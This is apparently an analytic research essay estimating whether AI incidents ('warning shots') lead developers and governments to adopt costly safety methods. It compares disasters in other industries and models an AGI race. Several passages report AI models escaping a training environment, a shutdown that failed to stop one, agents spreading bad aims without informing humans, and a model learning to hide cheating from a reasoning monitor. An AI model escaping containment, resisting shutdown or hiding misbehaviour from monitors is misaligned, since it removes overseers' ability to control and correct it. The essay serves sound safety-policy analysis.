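The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property. The break-in met neither threshold. New York's law was also not yet in force, since it takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

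Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required disclosure, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. No law covered the security of models that developers use only internally, either. The state laws thus leave out incidents that reveal a danger before it causes mass harm, which are the most useful as warnings.

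Some official reactions have a documented link to the incident. Fifteen state attorneys general and leaders of a House subcommittee wrote to OpenAI about it. In late August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena as part of an investigation into the incident, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. These steps put pressure on OpenAI and may reveal more facts, but they don't require any developer to use a safety method.

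The link to legislation is weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes two proposals from late July. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a new version of a bill that would require developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to quickly turn off AI systems they had lost control of. According to the post, it may be too soon to credit the incident with either proposal. Obernolte and Trahan had already revised their bill several times, so the incident can't have prompted the original bill, though it may have won it more support.

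In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more demanding bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). The bill has not become law.

The broadest government action was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline for minimum standards for internal controls is 31 January 2027, according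 to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident and nine days after the second escape. The timing makes it plausible that these events influenced the accord but doesn't prove it, since officials were also reacting to rapid advances in AI and to requests from the industry. The accord's near-term obligations, a safety team and an auditor, cost very little compared with a pause or with tripling a model's computing needs. They could still make expensive methods easier to adopt later, because developers are more likely to accept a burden if someone can check that their rivals have accepted it too. However, the six companies include no Chinese developer.

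### Which methods the incident brought into use

OpenAI moved quickest where it could extend a method it already had. Within four weeks of disclosing the incident, it had made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for a large class of research work. It could not have developed and tested such a system in that time, which supports preparing methods before a crisis. But OpenAI had developed its monitoring without a crisis, so the example also supports work on methods that are easy to adopt and that developers can be led to use more widely by a crisis.

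The training-data method fits that pattern. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company "continues to expand" the alignment data it uses early in training, including material on unauthorised access, destructive actions and the values a model should have. "Continues" implies that this work began before the incident. Developers are therefore more likely to adopt such methods without a crisis, but outside researchers have less to add. If the chance that nobody else would develop the training-data method is 10% instead of 20%, and the researchers' lead is six months instead of a year, their advance contribution falls from 0.18 to about 0.1.

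The case is only weak evidence about whether developers would adopt a finished method for stepwise checking, in which a model waits for approval at every step. No developer adopted such a method, but nobody had a finished version to offer, so OpenAI never had to accept or refuse one.

Pausing is a better measure of willingness to make large sacrifices, because any developer can do it without years of research. OpenAI held back its most advanced work for weeks because of the incident, and no rival is known to have joined it. The pauses don't count as adoption under the definition used here, both because they covered one company and because they ended while the risk remained.

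The isolation of training environments suggests a more hopeful possibility, that each clear warning shot makes adoption more likely. In July, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that OpenAI's test environment had never been truly sealed, because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf contrasted this with nuclear plants, which often physically cut critical systems off from the internet. In August, OpenAI restricted network access but kept some indirect routes for particular tasks. After the second escape, it barred internet access from its most advanced training and, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes, built offline environments. OpenAI thus took two incidents to adopt a stricter method that was already well known in other industries. If that is typical, an estimate of the chance of adoption based on a single warning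 shot will be too low.

The September escape also strengthens the case for checking a model's actions before it takes them. OpenAI detected the breach quickly through monitoring, but stopping the model then depended on a shutdown, which failed. Stepwise checking would have required the model to wait for approval before its next step.

OpenAI already sells a limited version of this idea. Its coding product Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks actions that need special permissions before they run. Preliminary experiments found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt OpenAI examined from the Hugging Face incident. The company's plan for its research environments relies mainly on monitors that alert people, with automatic shutdown as a goal.

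After the incident, OpenAI accepted an overhead of about 20% on internal work and, if the largest run restarted in October, a delay of at most ten weeks. Full stepwise checking would require an overhead of 200% and a delay of four months, so an incident of this size seems unlikely to lead even the most affected company to adopt it. The version in which a probe clears nine steps in ten has an overhead of about 20%, which OpenAI has shown it will accept. If the three researchers could also shorten the four-month delay, a developer might adopt that version after another incident like this one.

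## The chance that a warning shot brings adoption of a costly method

A clearer warning shot than the Hugging Face incident might persuade developers to accept a heavier burden than OpenAI did. Nobody has seen how AI developers and governments react to a clearer one, so we have to estimate the chance of adoption from accidents in other industries and from arguments about how governments and competitors behave under threat.

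### From a warning shot to adoption

A costly method comes into lasting use after a warning shot only if all of these things happen:

1. Investigators correctly diagnose what went wrong, and decision-makers accept the diagnosis.
2. The response targets that cause.
3. Decision-makers know about the method and judge it feasible.
4. A government requires the method, or all the major developers agree to use it.
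5. The method stays in force for as long as the danger lasts.

The chance of a clearer warning shot already accounts for most of the risk of misdiagnosis, because an incident counts only if decision-makers publicly blame it on what the system was trying to do. They could still change their minds if a later investigation pointed to a careless contractor or a badly designed test.

Officials who accept the diagnosis may still ask for something else, such as better sandboxes, which voters will understand more easily. The formula assumes that a working version of the method exists, but a prototype in a research paper won't help if none of the officials' advisers has read the paper, or if developers persuade them that the method would never work on a large model.

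### Four disasters in other industries

**Double hulls after the Exxon Valdez.** In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Double hulls, a costly method of putting a second steel skin around the cargo, already existed. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, 4% of the world's tankers had them in 1990.

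The industry objected, and the Los Angeles Times' *Industry Balks at Proposed Tanker Law* reported that a second hull would add significantly to the $70 million to $80 million price of a new supertanker. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether double hulls would reduce spills like the one in Alaska. Congress still passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the accident. The act required double hulls on new tankers but let owners keep many single-hulled ships in US waters until 2010, and some until 2015. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Environmental Defense Calls For Accelerated Phase-In Of Double-Hulled Oil Tankers* blames the later date on last-minute changes requested by the oil industry. gCaptain's *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* explains the delay more sympathetically, saying that old ships were difficult to convert and that scrapping them quickly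 would have disrupted world shipping.

The trade newspaper TradeWinds reported that only 10% of the world's tankers had double hulls by 1994, and that the full switch took more than 20 years. Such a delay matters less for AI because developers replace their best models within months, while ships last for decades. A rule that covered only new models would soon cover the most dangerous ones. The 17 months it took to pass the law is therefore a more useful figure for AI than the time it took to replace the ships.

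**Reactor rules after Three Mile Island.** In March 1979 a valve stuck open at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission reported within seven months and blamed training, control rooms and management more than hardware. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued an action plan in May 1980 and detailed requirements that November, including better operator training, an engineering adviser on every shift, redesigned control rooms and new emergency centres. Most used known techniques, and most remain in force.

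This is the most encouraging of the four cases, but it happened in unusually favourable conditions. One regulator could shut down any commercial reactor in the country. The utilities were mostly local monopolies that could pass their costs on to customers, so a safer plant didn't lose business to a less safe one.

**Drilling rules after Deepwater Horizon.** In April 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. The government stopped new deepwater drilling for about five months and issued its first new safety rules that October. The main rule on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a runaway well, came only in April 2016. It required a second set of pipe-cutting blades, which some rigs already had. A new administration loosened the rule in 2019, and the next one restored part of it in 2023.

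**Gain-of-function research after COVID-19.** Gain-of-function experiments alter a virus or other agent in ways that can make it more dangerous. Some people suspect such work caused the pandemic, though its origin remains disputed. Stopping the experiments required no new invention, and the US government had already paused funding for some of them between 2014 and 2017. It suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the suspension into a prohibition, which NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as the first explicit one.

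The prohibition covers only research that receives federal money. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Agencies had 180 days to write detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension was to stay in force until they did. A researcher who fails to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university laboratory, but not to an AI company funded by investment and sales.

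Critics also doubt that the policy is well targeted. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the broad definitions could hinder responses to future outbreaks. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

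| Disaster | Costly method ready beforehand? | Did regulators require it? | Time to the requirement | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Mostly | Yes | 14 to 20 months | Mostly still in force |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes, first for new ships | 17 months | Still in force |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Partly | Partly | 6 months for the first rules, 6 years for the main one | Main rule loosened after 3 years, partly restored after 7 |
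| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Only for US federal funding | 5 years to a suspension, 6 to a prohibition | Too early to tell |

Two of the four disasters therefore led to a lasting requirement within about a year and a half. Neither requirement was as burdensome as stepwise checking. The US government also had leverage over nearly everyone concerned. Most tankers sailed under foreign flags, but their owners needed access to American ports. A Chinese AI developer, by contrast, can build a dangerous model without selling anything in the United States.

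### Why famous disasters mislead

People remember the Exxon Valdez partly because a law followed it. A list of famous disasters therefore contains too many that changed the rules, and any estimate from it of how often disasters change the rules will be too high.

Three tanker accidents before the Exxon Valdez did not bring adoption of double hulls. The Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, the Argo Merchant off Massachusetts in 1976 and the Amoco Cadiz off Brittany in 1978. The Amoco Cadiz spilled about six times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez. The United States proposed double bottoms, a partial version of the double hull, at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, but other countries rejected them and chose cheaper measures. Adding these three spills to the four cases in the table lowers the success rate from two in four to two in seven.

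That figure is biased too, because the three additions come from one industry and all of them failed. It may also be too pessimistic about a series of accidents, since an accident that changes nothing by itself can still help the next one bring change. In 1989 Congress could return to the proposals of the 1970s, and two later spills off Europe, from the Erika in 1999 and the Prestige in 2002, led governments to bring forward the international phase-out of single hulls.

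Luck affects which methods benefit from a warning shot. A columnist for MarineLink, a shipping news site, points out that the Exxon Valdez would have caused a very bad spill even with a double bottom, and that sceptics would then have called the spill proof that double bottoms don't work. The accident helped the case for double bottoms only because the ship lacked one. Similarly, if a developer is using a weak version of stepwise checking when an AI disaster happens, officials may conclude that checking has failed, even though the full version might have prevented the harm.

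### Whether preparation makes a demand easier to impose

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that researchers can raise the chance of adoption as well as estimate it. He uses the term *governance demand* for social or political pressure on companies to make their technology produce or avoid some large effect. Laws and professional standards usually have to look achievable before anyone will pass them. Publishing a partial solution in advance shows that a demand can be met, which makes the demand harder for companies to dismiss.

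According to Critch, if the algorithms needed to meet a demand are ten years of research away, large companies can easily claim that meeting it is impossible, whether or not they mean to mislead. That claim is harder to make if the algorithms are one year away, and harder still if they exist. A company that meets the demand voluntarily weakens its rivals' excuses further. Critch adds that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because false claims of feasibility would make true ones less credible.

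The history of double hulls fits this account well. In April 1990, while much of the industry was still arguing that double hulls could make ships less stable, Conoco said it would order tankers with them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Conoco Says It Will Order Oil Tankers With Double Hulls*. Congress passed the law four months later.

The mid-deck tanker, a rival to the double hull, has a horizontal deck partway up the cargo tanks. If rocks pierce the bottom, the sea's greater pressure pushes water in and keeps most of the oil from running out. International rules allowed the design as an alternative, but the United States objected that it was unproven, and Maritime Reporter (1992) noted that nobody was building or operating such a ship. In December 1992 the Coast Guard advised Congress to allow only double hulls, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *TANKER INDUSTRY PROGRESSING IN CLEARING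 UP OPERATIONS*.

The double hull's readiness mattered more than proof that it was the best design. Congress chose it seven months before the National Research Council's comparison of 17 designs appeared. The comparison found that the double hull was among the best values, but that no design was superior in every kind of accident (reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991)). For the three researchers, this suggests that a working prototype officials can inspect is worth more than a theoretical case that stepwise checking beats its alternatives.

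Koen Holtman, who used to work for a medical equipment company, disputed part of the argument in a comment on Critch's post. He thinks a lack of techniques is not a significant obstacle to oversight of AI companies, because governments could apply the measures used for medical companies to powerful AI systems without any technical innovation. Medical companies must document every step of development and quality control. Regulators audit the records and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough.

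Events in 2026 support Holtman on this point. The measures that the White House obtained after the Hugging Face incident, internal safety teams and outside auditors, required no new alignment research. But an auditor can only check whether a company follows its procedures. If the danger is that a model has the wrong aims, somebody still needs a procedure that works, and a government can't require developers to run a checking model that nobody knows how to build. Holtman accepted this for some problems. He ranked research on *corrigibility* (keeping AI systems willing to accept correction) higher than Critch had, because it has no low-tech substitute.

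Holtman's point that low-tech measures are always available also raises a problem for costly methods, because officials who want to be seen to act after a warning shot can choose audits and stop there. People preparing for a warning shot have to overcome that temptation as well as the companies' claim that nothing can be done.

If Critch is right, the formula slightly undervalues advance research, because it counts only the increase in the chance that a method is ready. Suppose, as before, that the research raises that chance from 30% to 50%. Suppose also that a ready method has a 10% chance of adoption after a shot if officials have known about it for years, but 8% if someone finished it only recently. The research then adds 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.026 to the chance of use after a shot. The original formula gives 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020, so including the effect on officials raises the value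 of the research by 30%.

### The argument from the pandemic

*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses COVID-19 to argue that governments won't respond sensibly to a warning shot. It describes advice given to members of the effective altruism movement in early 2021 to try to make government policy on biological risks sane, as practice for AI. According to this advice, if they couldn't get the world to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed millions, they shouldn't expect coordination on AI.

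The comparison is meant to give governments an easier case than AI. Public money pays for much of the dangerous biology research, and few people have a financial interest in continuing it. With AI, there are enormous economic incentives to rush ahead, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet Soares judged that by October 2022 the biology campaign had achieved "approximately nothing".

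Soares considers two reasons for hope. One is that governments might need to do only a little for AI to go well, which Soares finds hard to understand. The other is that people worried about these risks were young and had little influence in 2021, but would be senior advisers by a later crisis. Soares has some sympathy for this but doubts that good advisers make much difference.

Several readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. One listed cases in which governments had acted sensibly, or at least strongly, against a threat, including the Year 2000 computer bug, the tracking of dangerous asteroids and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. Another replied that controlling AI is harder than any of these, so a plan that relies on governments needs them to do better than they ever have. A third, sympathetic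 to government work, pointed out that campaigners normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years.

The prohibition of July 2026 weakens the claim that a pandemic could not move the government at all. But it came six years after the pandemic began, as the experienced campaigners would have predicted, and it is far from the worldwide ban that Soares had in mind. The delay is the main problem for AI, because if AI systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe within five years, a reform that takes six could come too late to prevent it.

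Two readers in the discussion also cited rough estimates. One quoted someone who put the chance of sane government behaviour on AI, with the help of warning shots, at perhaps 10%. Another reported a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The second estimate now looks too low, given how many employees of the leading companies asked for help to slow down in July 2026. Neither estimate measures the chance of adopting a costly method, which requires more than a change of attitude.

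### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Soares doubts that governments are competent enough to respond. The economist David Tan reaches a similar conclusion about perfectly rational competitors. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The leader deploys first, and the follower doesn't deploy. Let *V* be the value of the AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the probability that it is aligned, *S* the follower's share of the prize and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. Their expected payoffs are:

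**Leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I**

**Follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D**

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*) × *D*, is the same in both, so it cancels out. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*) × *π*), however large *D* is.

Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is zero. Each player then wants to lead once *V*, the value of the AGI, exceeds 20. If *V* and *D* are both 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50, so leading is better by 40. If a warning shot convinces both players that *D* is 200, the expected losses rise to 60 and 100, but the difference is still 40. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. This region grows as *D* rises.

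A warning shot could even speed up the race. If a player believes its own system has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 40% chance, letting the rival win adds a tenth of *D* to the player's expected loss. A warning shot that makes a catastrophe look worse raises the player's estimate of *D*, which gives it more reason to try to win.

The result assumes that the players care only about expected value, that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe hurts both equally. Most importantly, it assumes that a player who holds back doesn't prevent the deployment, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which the players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment would exceed the first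 mover's gain. The game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also allows a stable slowdown, because each firm's speed affects the danger. Tan replies that the real race is already under way and that players take their rivals' acceleration for granted.

The result would not hold if the payoffs changed. A government could make the leader post a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if the system lacked an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader would pay, the cost wouldn't cancel out. In Tan's model, a sum of 2*D* eliminates the suicide region. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller sum would still discourage some reckless deployments. The players could also agree to share the prize. With the numbers above and *D* at 100, the follower would need about 45% of it. Inspections would help while both players were far from AGI,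 but a player who learned that its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

Tan therefore accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments impose such measures. The model is a much stronger argument against relying on voluntary restraint than against regulation.

It also doesn't let the players choose a safety method, which is the choice that matters most here. They decide only when to deploy. Suppose the leader could adopt a method that raises *π* from 0.5 to 0.8 and causes no delay, but reduces its payoff by 10. If *V* and *D* are both 100, adopting the method improves the leader's payoff from −10 to 40, after that reduction. If *D* is 200, the payoff improves from −60 to 20. The gain rises from 50 to 80 because *D* no longer cancels out, so a warning shot that raises *D* makes the method more attractive.

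Delay changes this, because a player who was certain to lose to a rival without the method would refuse to use it, however high *D* was. If defeat is possible but not certain, the player should use the method when the chance of being overtaken is below 56% for a *D* of 100, or below 67% for a *D* of 200. Tan's result therefore applies in full only to methods that make losing the race certain. For stepwise checking, the four-month delay may be a bigger obstacle than the extra computing, and a warning shot would probably do less to overcome the delay. The researchers could improve the chance of adoption by working to shorten the delay first.

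### What developers say they would accept

Leading developers have indicated that they may not take costly measures unless their rivals do too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 stated that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

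OpenAI goes further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

All of these conditions concern what other developers do, and none is an incident after which the company would accept a heavy alignment tax alone. Such statements are convenient for a company, which can sound willing while setting a condition that only governments or its rivals can satisfy. But they are consistent with what happened after July, when OpenAI's rivals searched their own records and kept training.

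If the developers mean what they say, their decisions will be closely linked. A requirement that binds everyone could lead them all to adopt stepwise checking at once, and without one, probably none would use it for long. Multiplying separate estimates of each company's chance of adoption would therefore give a figure far too low.

### A defensible range

The table gives low, middle and high estimates of the chance that each step succeeds. Each estimate assumes that a clearer warning shot has happened, that a working version of stepwise checking exists and that the earlier steps have succeeded.

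| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers keep to the correct diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The response targets the model's aims or actions, and not only containment | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Decision-makers know about stepwise checking and judge it feasible | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| A government requires it or all major developers agree to it, within 18 months | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
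| It stays in force while the danger lasts | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| **All five multiplied** | **1%** | **6%** | **20%** |

These numbers are judgements. The estimate for targeting is moderate because officials concentrated on containment after July, though a clearer warning shot would make that response harder to defend. The estimate for the requirement is the lowest because no existing body has authority over all the leading developers. The estimate for durability reflects that the reactor rules lasted, while a new administration weakened the drilling rules within three years.

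Multiplying five cautious estimates can produce too low an answer, so the result should be checked against an outside figure. The obvious one is the success rate of two in seven, but it comes from industries where the safety measures cost much less and governments had more control over the companies. Those differences are a reason to go well below 29%, though not necessarily as low as 6%. About 10% seems a reasonable central estimate for full stepwise checking, with a range from 3% to 20%. The 42% in the earlier invented example is too high. Someone could defend a figure above 20% if they expect either that the United States and China will reach an agreement both can verify or that the next clear warning shot will kill many people.

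The less demanding version, in which a probe clears nine steps in ten, is more likely to be adopted after a warning shot. A probability of 15% to 40% seems defensible if the researchers can also shorten the delay.

The disasters also suggest that the six months allowed for governments and companies to agree was too short, since the two quickest lasting requirements took 14 and 17 months. If agreement takes 18 months and building the full version takes a year, a warning shot must come two and a half years before the danger, instead of one and a half. With the same falling rate of incidents and the same weights on the three possible dates, the chance of a clearer shot in time drops from 37% to about 29%. With a 10% chance of adoption after such a shot, the chance that full stepwise checking comes into use because of one is about 3%, with a range of roughly 1% to 6%, down from the earlier figure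 of 16%.

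## The benefit if adopted, and what advance research adds

There is only about a 3% chance that a crisis brings full stepwise checking into use, so the method has to do much more good than the training-data method to be worth preparing. How much good it would do depends mainly on how hard alignment is. The three researchers' contribution would depend on how fast others could do the same work after a crisis.

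### How hard alignment might be

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. At the steam-engine level, developers can succeed by noticing and fixing faults.

Some researchers think alignment is close to that level. Language models learn a lot about human values from their training text, and developers can learn from each model's mistakes because they release many slightly better models in succession. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, estimated a 5–8% chance that AI causes human extinction even if alignment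 research made no further progress, down from an earlier estimate of 40–50%. On that view, no safety method can lower the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points.

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", although several early reasoning models had lied or cheated on tests. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

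In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned but argues that developers have not yet faced the conditions that would make alignment hard. People can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it misbehaved, and the misaligned models found so far were easy to recognise because they wrote down their bad reasoning. Once models do work too complex for people to judge, developers lose the feedback they use to correct mistakes.

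In early 2024 Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources of misalignment. The largest estimate, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any such task, so the training could produce a system that seeks them and behaves well only to keep its aims from being changed. Hubinger estimated 10–15% for reinforcement learning bringing out a misaligned personality the model had picked up from its training text, and 5–10% for learning to predict text producing a misaligned system by itself. Hubinger has since lowered the last figure to 1–5%. If the other two estimates still hold and the sources don't overlap, the total is 31–45%.

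The Hugging Face incident came after all these estimates. It counts against the most optimistic view, since agents picked up bad aims from one another and none of them told a human. But it doesn't show that alignment is very hard, because investigators could still read what the agents had written.

The table divides the possibilities into three levels. The probabilities are illustrative, and the risks are those that remain if developers are able to adopt each method.

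| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Risk of catastrophe with neither method | Fall from the training-data method | Further fall from stepwise checking | Chance of a clearer shot in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 4% | 2 points | 1 point | 10% |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 40% | 3 points | 15 points | 45% |
| Very hard | 20% | 90% | 0 points | 0 points | 35% |
| **Weighted average** | | **36%** | **2.0 points** | **6.4 points** | **29%** |

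If alignment is easy, the training-data method and others like it remove most of the danger, and stepwise checking can remove only part of the rest. If it is moderately hard, some systems will have bad aims that training misses, and a checker that blocks their actions could decide the outcome. If it is very hard, a weaker model can't evaluate what a much stronger one is doing. Hubinger describes *control*, the family of methods that includes stepwise checking, as a second layer of defence that works for some range of capabilities. Greenblatt told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

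The simple average undervalues stepwise checking, because developers would probably adopt it only after a clearer warning shot, and such a shot is unlikely if alignment is easy. A shot is most likely if alignment is moderately hard, because systems then misbehave but can't reliably hide it. The chances of a shot in the last column average 29%, the estimate reached earlier. If one occurs, the probability that alignment is moderately hard rises from 40% to 62% (0.4 × 0.45 ÷ 0.29), and the expected benefit of stepwise checking rises to about 9.4 points.

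This figure doesn't depend much on how optimistic people are at the start. Someone who puts the three levels at 70%, 20% and 10% gets 7.3 points, because a shot would change that person's mind too. Their optimism mostly lowers the chance of a shot, from 29% to about 20%. The figure depends more on the 15 points in the middle row. The benefit given a shot is about 3 points if the true value in that row is 5, and about 16 if it is 25.

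### Real candidates for a costly method

Stepwise checking is an invented example, but researchers have proposed real methods that would cost at least as much. The most ambitious is a *formal safety guarantee*, under which an AI system acts only if a mathematical proof shows that the action is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes the design, which needs a mathematical model of whatever the system can affect, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a program that checks the proof. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has said that companies must make AI "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Ordinary testing could hardly show that a system is that safe.

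Proofs of this kind work for small programs. In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly two person-years to write. The proof took about 20, including work on new tools, and so added around 900% to the development effort.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But a proof about an AI system's actions is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes, and nobody can write an accurate mathematical model of how a persuasive message will affect its reader. A proof-based guarantee may suit a system that balances a power grid, but a developer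 that sold only systems with such guarantees would have to give up general assistants.

A less drastic proposal is to avoid model designs whose reasoning people can't read. Such a model could, for example, pass internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this with a small model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The method beat written reasoning on a logic test that required planning but did worse on school mathematics.

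Readable reasoning helps people catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on coding tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the most common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Hubinger expects written reasoning to reveal a model's aims reliably only when the model has to write them down to finish the task.

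This method requires little extra computing as long as written reasoning remains competitive. If a rival's design reasoned in a form people can't read and got the same results with half the computing, developers who stayed with text would need twice as much. An agreement to avoid such designs would therefore be easiest to reach before anyone depends on them, which is a reason not to wait for a crisis.

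Hubinger's analysis suggests another candidate, which Hubinger doesn't propose: developers could stop using reinforcement learning to train models on long real-world goals. The evidence that this is necessary is mostly theoretical, because developers have done little of this training so far. The cost would be very high, since an AI system that could run a business would be worth a great deal. Stopping requires no new technique, so advance research could add only evidence that it is necessary. Hubinger recommends *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them, and thinks they can probably now be used to study this kind of training.

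The candidates differ in what preparation can achieve. Formal guarantees need years of research before anyone could adopt them for general systems. The main obstacle to adopting the other two is persuading developers to give something up.

### What Greenblatt's plans measure

Greenblatt's ranking of safety plans gives a rough limit on what all safety efforts together could achieve. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to build political will. Greenblatt has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try".

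The 68-point gap is far larger than the benefit of any one method, because Plan A also brings ten years of research, a slow and controlled increase in AI's abilities, and governments that can hold developers to it. Crediting stepwise checking with the whole gap would wrongly include the value of time and political will. The estimate of 9.4 points for stepwise checking is about a seventh of the gap, which is already a lot for one method among many.

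Greenblatt considers how likely and how risky each plan is, and concludes that people should mainly try to improve Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This counts against slow methods such as full stepwise checking, which would take three years from the start, with two for the prototype and one for the full version. If the prototype already existed, it would take one year.

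| Plan | Time or resources for safety work | Could developers build the full method if research started then? | Could they build it with a prototype ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 to 3 years | Only with the full 3 years | Yes |
| C | 2 to 9 months | No | No |
| D | A small team with limited computing | No | No |
| E | Almost none | No | No |

Preparation makes the difference only under Plan B. Under Plan A, researchers would have time to start afterwards. Under Plans C and D, even a finished prototype comes too late, unless the researchers have designed a version that a company can install within months. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a research plan for a responsible company in a Plan C situation. A short version of stepwise checking would have to be worth including in a plan like that. The version in which a probe clears nine steps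 in ten is a better candidate than the full version.

### From a first result to the largest models

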